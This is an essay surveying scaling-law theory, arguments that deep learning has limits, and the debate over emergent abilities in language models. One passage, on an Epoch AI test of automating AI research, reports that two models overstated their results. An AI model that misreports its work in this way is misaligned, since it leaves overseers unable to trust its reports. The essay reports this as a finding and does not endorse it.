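The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 tokens into groups according to which weights mattered for predicting them, and treated the size of each group as the frequency of a skill. The scaling of loss in the same family of models implied that frequencies should fall with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but also with very different scaling laws. Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model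 sizes rather than in a single jump. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

A third explanation, superposition, comes from geometry. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. There are over 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand numbers in the list, so the tokens' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. They overlap, which causes errors. In a model of width m, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, therefore predict that this part of the loss is inversely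 proportional to width, almost regardless of how common each feature is. In four families of openly available models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. But a model's size also depends on its depth, the number of layers. Liu and colleagues did not know how loss depends on depth, so they could not predict the exponent for parameters.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fill that gap. They argue that loss is also inversely proportional to depth, because layers independently reduce errors and their results average out. They trace an exponent of 1/3 for training time to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The number of parameters grows roughly as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the exponent for parameters is also 1/3. When compute is divided optimally between model size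 and data, each grows as the square root of compute, so the exponent for compute is 1/6.

These numbers would hold for nearly any text and any current architecture. The data exponent for DeepMind's Chinchilla models was 0.28 in the original analysis and 0.37 in a later one, on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and their evidence on training time is stronger than their evidence on width and depth.

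### Can theory predict the exponent?

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings. They single out one piece of recent progress, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which calculates an exponent from two measurable properties of a text.

Their idea is that more data lets a model make use of words farther back. Words that are close together in a text are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). Meanwhile, random noise in a sample of P tokens has a size of about P^(−1/2). A model can detect a relation only if it stands out from the noise, so the longest usable distance n* is the one at which the two are equal:

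n*^(−β) = P^(−1/2), which gives n* = P^(1/(2β))

The other property is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. Uncertainty about that token falls toward its minimum as n^(−γ), where n is the context length in tokens. Substituting n* for n gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it is about 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on different amounts of each text, and the losses fell at rates consistent with both predictions. They adjusted nothing to make the curves fit, so this was a much harder test than the one the skills explanation passed.

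The result does not yet give forecasters what they need. Cagnetta and colleagues had to train language models to estimate γ, so they did not obtain the exponent from the text alone. Their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while leading models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more and train on trillions of tokens. The formula also applies only when data is what limits performance, so it gives no exponent for compute.

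Other work from 2026 makes it harder to say what sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues derive it from the text, whereas Liu and Gore hold that the details of the text barely affect it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks around a randomly connected network of 8,000 points. These data contain no power laws, but the loss followed one. So a scaling law doesn't require the uneven frequencies that the skills explanation relies on, though they may still shape the scaling law for language. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on simpler and simpler imitations of English, the exponent for parameters changed steadily while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

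Architecture may also affect how steeply loss falls as compute increases. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports designs that make the curve steeper, whereas the conventional view is that a better design only shifts the whole curve down. In the best of these designs, the network gains layers partway through training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10^20 operations, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21. Chen and colleagues project 2.7 times at 10^25. The largest run used eight times the compute of any run used to fit the curve and still landed on it, but the projection to 10^25 is for thousands of times more compute than that.

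Mathematicians are working on stricter derivations, mostly for much simpler systems. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that none of the rigorous analyses covers transformers. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a law for a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, and describe first-principles explanations as limited "even in simple settings". In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) attempt a general treatment of GPT-like networks and say that it partially answers how to predict exponents. In their bounds, the error from unfinished training shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, whereas Liu and Gore derive a power law for training time. Theorists don't yet agree on the exponents or on the shape of every part of the curve.

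Small differences between exponents have large consequences over the increases in compute that forecasters consider:

| Exponent for compute | Reducible loss left after a thousandfold increase | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% | About 1,000,000 times |
| 0.07 | 62% | About 20,000 times |
| 1/6 (Liu and Gore) | 32% | 64 times |

The last row is not directly comparable with the older published exponents of about 0.05, because those leave out the irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this omission can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Over the range that researchers have measured, a steeper curve that levels off above zero can look much like a shallower curve that falls toward zero. The two curves separate beyond that range, which is where forecasters want to know how much improvement is left.

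Developers can forecast the next model's performance without a theory, because they can measure the scaling exponent on smaller models. Forecasting across a thousandfold increase in scale requires assuming that the same exponent will hold and that no new design will change it. With a good theory, we could predict when those assumptions fail, but current theories conflict on whether data or architecture can change the exponent at all.

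### The dispute over whether a theory is possible

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less optimistic. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he finds the predictive reach of theory "narrowly circumscribed". He names two exceptions, the analysis of infinitely wide networks and scaling laws, and Simon and colleagues also list both. He compares deep learning with physics, where one theory of gravity explains both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. Few theories of deep learning extend so far beyond the cases that inspired them.

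Nguyen's examples of what theory can't predict are directly relevant to forecasts of AGI. Researchers have no generally reliable way to tell when an input differs so much from the training data that a network will fail on it. They also can't predict which tiny changes to an image will make a network misclassify it. A system that could do the full range of human work would constantly meet unfamiliar situations, so a forecaster would want to know how well networks handle them.

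He also asks why critics call deep learning "alchemy" but don't say the same of medicine, which often works without a full explanation. He answers that mature sciences can assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell. When a neural network behaves oddly, the cause could lie in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training method, the data or several of these at once. He accepts that some networks may have no description short enough for a person to understand.

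Nguyen disagrees with Simon and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Nguyen cites their paper as a sign that a theory may be at an early stage, and they accept that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. The two sides differ mainly over how much progress to expect in the next ten years or so.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections from people who expect little from deep learning theory. One objection is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers can now test ideas quickly on real systems, and that many more people have joined the field. Major sciences also took decades to develop. These are good reasons not to give up, but they don't help us predict when a theory will arrive.

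Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of the whole model is a long way off, but they defend "local theories" of single components. μP is a good example, since it helps developers train large models that nobody understands as a whole. This shows that theory can be useful, but local theories help forecasters less than they help developers, because forecasters need to know what the whole system will do.

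Some sceptics say that the missing piece is a theory of data, since a network can only learn structure that its data contain. Simon and colleagues think that we need both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn. The work of Cagnetta and colleagues supports this view, because their exponent depends on measurements of the text and on an assumption about how quickly deep networks learn from it.

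The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that people will need to understand AI to oversee it, and that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own. The third point is itself a forecast about AI, and nothing in learning mechanics supports it.

### From average loss to abilities

Even a complete theory of scaling laws would predict the average loss over all tokens, and an important ability can have almost no effect on that average. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten million, and acquiring it reduces the loss on those tokens by 5, a very large improvement. The average loss falls by 0.0000005, far too little to notice on a scaling curve. Two models can also have the same loss but different abilities. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with different degrees of superposition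 might reason differently, or respond differently to later training, at the same loss.

The skills explanation comes closest to bridging this gap. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Under their assumptions, a skill that is a hundred times rarer than another needs a hundred times as much data. Somebody could plausibly make this estimate for continuing a numbered list, but nobody knows which skills are involved in running a laboratory or how often each would help. Michaud and colleagues also treat skills as independent, though they acknowledge that some probably build on others. Their model covers only learning to predict text, not the later rounds of training.

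Simon and colleagues acknowledge this distance. They compare three levels of studying a network to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is like physics, and research that traces the mechanisms inside trained networks is like biology. The study of a model's capabilities falls under psychology, which they describe as the level farthest from their own. Their paper ends with ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws, but none is about when a model will gain a particular ability.

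## Have claimed limits of deep learning held up?

No theory yet predicts when a model will gain a particular ability, so people who expect deep learning to fall short of AGI have had to argue from other evidence. Some point to a kind of thinking that neural networks seem to lack, while others cite theorems or test scores that stay flat as models grow. These arguments all imply predictions about what later models will fail to do, and many are now old enough to check.

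Such doubts are common among researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It will be hard to show whether they were right, because "current approaches" keep changing. If the recent shift toward further training after the first round and more computing power when models are used produced AGI in 2028, someone who had doubted scaling in 2025 could fairly say that the survey question was about something else.

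### Generalising beyond the training data

Gary Marcus's main argument goes back to an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, but showed them only even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers they had never seen but failed on all the odd ones, even when he added neurons or layers. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110). The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so nothing had taught the network to copy a 1 there.

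In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) concluded that networks can fill in the gaps between their training examples but cannot reliably go beyond them. He traced many of his ten criticisms of deep learning to this weakness, including its need for large amounts of data and its trouble with open-ended inference. He also objected that networks learn correlations without any built-in representation of causes. For example, height and vocabulary rise together in children, but a network that learns this has no ready way to represent that growing up causes both. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with other techniques, above all the explicit manipulation of symbols that ordinary computer programs perform.

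Some of Marcus's claims did not last long. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person can apply this definition at once. Two years later, OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could read the definition of an invented word and use it correctly in a sentence. Marcus also thought deep learning had "little to offer" on common-sense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now routinely answer such questions.

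Marcus suggested in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that scaling might already be near the point of diminishing returns. As evidence, he described a story that he and a colleague gave GPT-3 to finish, about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. He also cited a contest to play NetHack, a game with a new dungeon every time, in which a program built on symbols had beaten the best deep learning entries by three to one. The blog Astral Codex Ten (2022) replied that later versions had quickly fixed most of the GPT errors on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. He later conceded that his essay hadn't anticipated how well OpenAI's research assistant, Deep Research, would work, but maintained that it was right about most other things, including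 continued trouble with reasoning and invented facts.

Astral Codex Ten and Marcus were judging different claims. Astral Codex Ten was right that a list of errors is a poor guide to what the next model will get wrong. Marcus was claiming that errors of the same general kind would keep appearing in unfamiliar situations, which no set of corrected examples can refute. Tasks that are new to the model provide better evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored near-perfectly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, in the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. That result counts against any general inability to cope with novelty, though the games have fixed rules.

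In 2022, Marcus also made five predictions that can be checked. Elon Musk had said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
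- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if a single system could do three of the tasks. The prediction about proofs is closest to failing, since Astra has already formalised OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, though one proof doesn't show that it can formalise "arbitrary" ones. The prediction about cooking has held so far. Whether the predictions about films, novels and code have held depends on what counts as "accurately" or "reliably", and Marcus gave no threshold.

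### Does success in mathematics carry over?

In November 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and compute would change this. A year later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September.

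Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result amazing but denied that it was a sign of AGI. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have done it alone. The proof also relied on Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, and on a Lean library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which led to little outside chess.

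Jay Kruer, an engineer, makes the same point about the Navier–Stokes result in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026). Kruer calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI, because a theorem's statement already specifies exactly what counts as success. In most work somebody has to write that specification, and if it has gaps, a model may satisfy the wording without doing the job. Writing a precise specification takes a lot of work. Kruer estimates that a typical processor project has about three engineers on specification and validation for every one on design.

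This claim is more useful than a general denial that AI can reason, because it implies that progress should be slow wherever answers are hard to check. But it weakens the case for a long wait in one respect, because Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus had recommended. In a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argues that AI companies have quietly begun to adopt symbolic methods while still claiming that scaling alone will work. If so, he may have been right that neural networks alone are not enough, and AGI could still come soon from networks that use symbolic tools.

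### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, objects to language models in particular. He considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In a lecture at Brown University in April, he said that these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). At his company, AMI Labs, he is developing "world models", which also use neural networks. They learn physical regularities and predict the results of actions.

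He gave his reasons in a talk in Seoul in October 2026, which IT之家 covered in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Text is fairly predictable, so predicting the next word works well for tasks such as programming and mathematics. Most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, or a robot that can do a new task without training.

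LeCun has also made a prediction that failed. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, because everybody finds this obvious. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. The following year, GPT-4 could answer such questions. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he assumed, although answering these questions is much easier than doing a physical task such as clearing a table.

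In talks from 2023, he gave a mathematical reason for expecting language models to fail at long tasks. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent and that the model can never recover. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Long answers can be right even when models make occasional errors, because models can correct them. If they couldn't, a model that made one error per thousand tokens would get a 1,000-token answer right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. But a model can notice a mistake in its own reasoning, run its code and see it crash, or submit a proof to Lean and correct the step that Lean rejects. Alpöge and Claude's proof runs to 250,000 pages, which would be practically impossible if errors couldn't be corrected. The calculation is still a fair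 warning about long tasks in which nothing reveals the errors.

LeCun's claim about robots and cars has held up much better, and it matters for forecasts whose definition of AGI includes physical work. The expert panel's definition covers only non-physical tasks, so a lasting failure in robotics would hardly affect the panel's forecast dates.

### Slow learning and fixed weights

The November 2025 essay is mainly about learning. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of playing against itself. The essay generously estimates a human professional's practice at 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. AlphaStar still needed over 2,500 times as much. It also stopped learning after training, so opponents who played it repeatedly could find its weaknesses. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*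 describes the same limit in language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them.

A system can adapt without changing its weights, which weakens the author's inference that AI cannot adapt quickly to change. It can use what it has read or done earlier in the same task, and keep notes for later. In the adapted setup, Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games this way about as efficiently as people, so AlphaStar's need for much more practice than people does not apply to every kind of learning. But nobody has shown that a model with fixed weights and a large file of notes can improve over months as an employee does, through thousands of small corrections. GPT-5 scored 0 for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 test, and the difficulty of long-term learning is one of the few conceptual limits that still seem to hold.

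### What theorems rule out

A theorem can show that a network will never do something, whatever its training. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks, called perceptrons, had severe limits. For example, a single layer of weights cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Minsky and Papert doubted that more complex networks would do much better. Marcus, himself a skeptic of neural networks, calls those doubts "unduly pessimistic" in hindsight. A second layer solves the two-input problem, and the theorem did not cover networks with two layers.

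A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of successive operations before it produces each token, however long the input is. This limits what it can compute. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that if its internal numbers have limited precision, a transformer that answers immediately can compute no more than a circuit of fixed depth whose gates count how many of their inputs are on.

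Given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, the obvious way to find the final order is to follow the instructions one at a time. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture about circuits is true, circuits of fixed depth cannot find the final order for lists of every length. A transformer may succeed on lists of 20 instructions, but it will fail at some length, and more training won't help.

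The limit applies only if the model has to answer immediately. If it writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, it can read the last line and work out the next one in a single easy step. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that when the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input (its square or cube, say), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the same year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers on tasks like the one with the cups and found that writing out the steps greatly improved their accuracy.

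These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that writing out intermediate steps beat answering directly only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Even so, the theorem about fixed depth now gives little reason to expect a barrier to AGI, since leading models routinely write out long chains of reasoning.

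In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue for a much broader limit, that nobody can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and can freely sample clean data on how people behave in different situations. The engineer must find a program, below a certain length, that is noticeably more likely than random choice to give a response a person might give. This is a very low standard for "human-like", and the proof assumes that a program meeting it exists.

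Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a method which always found such a program efficiently would also solve a learning problem known to be hard. The problem is to tell whether a short program can predict the data perfectly or no short program can do much better than chance. Solving it efficiently would imply fast randomised methods for every problem in a large class called NP, which nearly all experts believe is impossible. If they are right, the time needed to find such a program must grow faster than any polynomial as the situations become more complex.

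The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method works for every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns that hide a hard puzzle. Human behaviour is only one pattern and may be far easier to learn. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour is hard to learn for the systems people build, which favour some patterns over others.

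Guerzhoy's objection seems to rule out using the theorem as a forecast. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training even a network of three neurons is intractable in the worst case, but engineers have since trained enormous networks because their data are not the worst case. Moreover, AGI only has to be able to do the work, not behave like a person.

### Scores that stay flat

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "she sat on the bank of the river" and "he works at a bank". Guessing gets half the answers right.

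In 2020, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a task that involved comparing two sentences when it was given one worked example. This was true even of its largest version, which had 175 billion parameters and used about 3 × 10^23 operations of training compute. With several examples, it scored about 55% on one set of questions but still did no better than guessing on the official test. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause, because it reads from left to right and learns by predicting the next token, whereas comparing two sentences seems to require looking back and forth between them. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Their suspicion was reasonable, because BERT-Large, a far smaller model of that type, had scored about 70% after training on the task.

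DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations, also failed. Google then trained PaLM, which reads from left to right like GPT-3. Its 62-billion-parameter version used about as much compute as GPT-3. The 540-billion-parameter version used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly eight times as much, and scored clearly above chance. Wei and colleagues point out that it did so without any of the major changes in architecture that OpenAI's researchers had proposed. The left-to-right design therefore did not make the task impossible, though it may have made it harder to learn, since BERT-Large did well with far less compute.

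Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports a similar failure in two families of openly available models, OPT and Pythia. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy stayed at 19–20% from the smallest OPT model to the one with 30 billion parameters, below the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on those questions fell by 31% over the same range, which shows that falling loss need not bring better answers. On arithmetic, however, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

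Marín's result is weak evidence of a ceiling. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and leaves open whether the architecture or the training was at fault. Training the largest OPT model in the study took about 3 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU as a whole, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Marín's models were therefore just below the range where others had improved. Two of them also scored 50% and 44% on MMLU questions in another experiment in the paper, which suggests that the choice of questions or the scoring had a large effect.

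In a more recent failure, AI models fell short at AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are a poor measure of inventiveness.

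Many forecasts of early AGI rely on AI speeding up AI research, so this result is a small reason to be less confident that research will be fully automated within months. But it covers only one task and two models, and no series of larger models has failed in the same way.

### What a failure or a breakthrough proves

The less likely a failure would be without a permanent limit, the stronger the evidence it provides for one. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that language models can never do a certain task, and an 80% chance that the current model is too small to do it even if there is no such limit. When the model fails, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a limit from 20% to only 24%. Now suppose instead that models keep failing through several large increases in compute and changes in training, and that there was only a 10% chance of this without a limit. The probability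 then rises from 20% to 71%. GPT-3's failure on Word in Context was like the first case. The failure to build a car that can drive anywhere, after many years and many billions of dollars, is closer to the second, though it may reflect demanding safety standards as well as limited ability.

An explanation of the failure also helps, provided that one asks what would get around it. More steps would get around the limit in the fixed-depth theorem, and a way to catch errors would get around the one in LeCun's formula. Kruer's argument about specifications points to a problem with no equally simple remedy, so it is a better reason to expect slow progress outside mathematics.

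Breakthroughs are just as easy to misread. A model that does something critics called impossible refutes that claim and any other that rests on the same reasoning. The Riemann proof shows that language models can contribute to new and correct mathematics, but it is almost no evidence about AI's ability to cook. People also tend to remember the limits that models overcame more than the predicted advances that didn't arrive. Musk said in 2015 that fully self-driving cars were two years away, and repeated much the same forecast nearly every year until at least 2022. *2025 in AI predictions* lists similar misses, including Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and a programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year.

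The same mistake is possible in the other direction. The November 2025 essay put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000, partly because AI could not learn from video the way it learns from text. But a footnote in the essay said that this problem might or might not be solved within seven years, and that "we have no idea when". If the timing is that uncertain, the problem cannot justify such low odds.

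## Are emergent abilities real or produced by the choice of metric?

Several language models did no better than guessing on the Word in Context benchmark before a larger one succeeded. If many abilities appear this way, a forecaster who studies existing models will get no warning of what larger ones can do. In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere argued that such jumps were common. A year later, three researchers at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models' answers. The models that both groups studied are now obsolete, but the groups' disagreement still shapes how people discuss emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, introduces the topic by contrasting the two papers.

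### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. They took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how large systems gain properties that nobody could extrapolate from a few of their parts. On a graph of score against training compute, the score for an emergent ability stays flat near the level expected from guessing, then rises well above it. Extending the flat line would not have predicted the rise.

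Arithmetic is the best-known example. On a set of problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 operations. Wei and colleagues collected many such cases:

| Ability | Model family | Training compute | Parameters |
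|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10^22 | 7.1 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Gaining from written-out steps in maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |

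Many more examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by some 450 researchers. Two members of Wei's team sorted the tasks by hand into those where scores rose smoothly, those where scores jumped and those where no model beat random guessing. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed jumps, so the type of task was little help in predicting the next one. Scores often jumped on tasks involving analogies and word meanings, but did so less often than they had expected on mathematics. Models were still at the level of random guessing on dozens of tasks, which Wei and colleagues considered prime candidates for future jumps.

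The compute figures in the table apply to particular families of models and are not fixed properties of the abilities. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got a similar result with an 11-billion-parameter model. A forecaster who knew the threshold for one family could therefore have been badly wrong about the next.

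### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. They suggested that the models had been improving steadily all along, and that harsh scoring had hidden the early progress. Their argument starts from the assumption that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as a power law:

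ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

p = exp(−ℓ(N))

As the loss falls smoothly toward zero, p rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the answer to a question is L tokens long. The exact-match metric gives credit only if every token is right. If the model's chances on each token are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

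accuracy ≈ p^L

A more lenient examiner could count the wrong tokens instead. The model gets each token wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of errors is

errors ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring give very different pictures of the same improvement:

| Probability of each correct token (p) | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
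| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, the model's errors fall from five to two, but its accuracy rises by only 11 percentage points. From the second row to the third, errors fall by another 1.5 and accuracy rises by 49 points. Someone who saw only the accuracy column would think that most of the learning happened late. The effect is stronger for longer answers and disappears for single-token answers, where accuracy is simply p. The same formula, which LeCun used to argue that long answers are bound to fail, also shows how quickly they start to succeed once errors become rare.

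Small tests exaggerate the jump in performance. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, and a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong. A researcher might then conclude that the model can't do the task at all. The test would need about 3,000 questions to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four models in the GPT-3 family, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A gradual rise in ability anywhere in that gap would look sudden.

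Published scores for three-digit addition show how the formula can smooth out a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If we assume for simplicity that every answer has three digits and that the model's chances on each are equal and independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The first increase came from roughly doubling the compute and the second from multiplying it by almost 14, so accuracy per digit rose less per doubling in the second step, even though the score for whole answers rose far more. This calculation doesn't test the explanation, because it assumes that the formula holds.

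The formula also assumes that a model's errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues know this is false, since one wrong digit can cause an error in the next, but they defend the assumption as an approximation that gives curves of the right general shape.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. The usual metric gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general idea using a hidden score, z = a·log s + b, which grows steadily with scale s, and a pass mark τ. The model always fails when z is below τ and always passes when z is above it.

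That accounts for a jump on one question. A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, and if some are much harder than others, models will start to pass them at different scales and the average score will rise gradually. The whole benchmark jumps only if models reach the pass mark on many questions at about the same scale, and the threshold argument doesn't explain why they would.

### Three tests of the explanation

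Schaeffer and colleagues began with the GPT-3 models because anyone could pay to query them. They collected the models' answers to problems that involved multiplying two-digit numbers or adding four-digit numbers. When the correct answer was four or five digits long, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. Since the answers were the same, the difference could only come from the scoring.

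They also wrote more test questions. On these larger tests, even the smallest model sometimes got the exact answer, and did so more often than by chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor for each extra digit, as p^L predicts.

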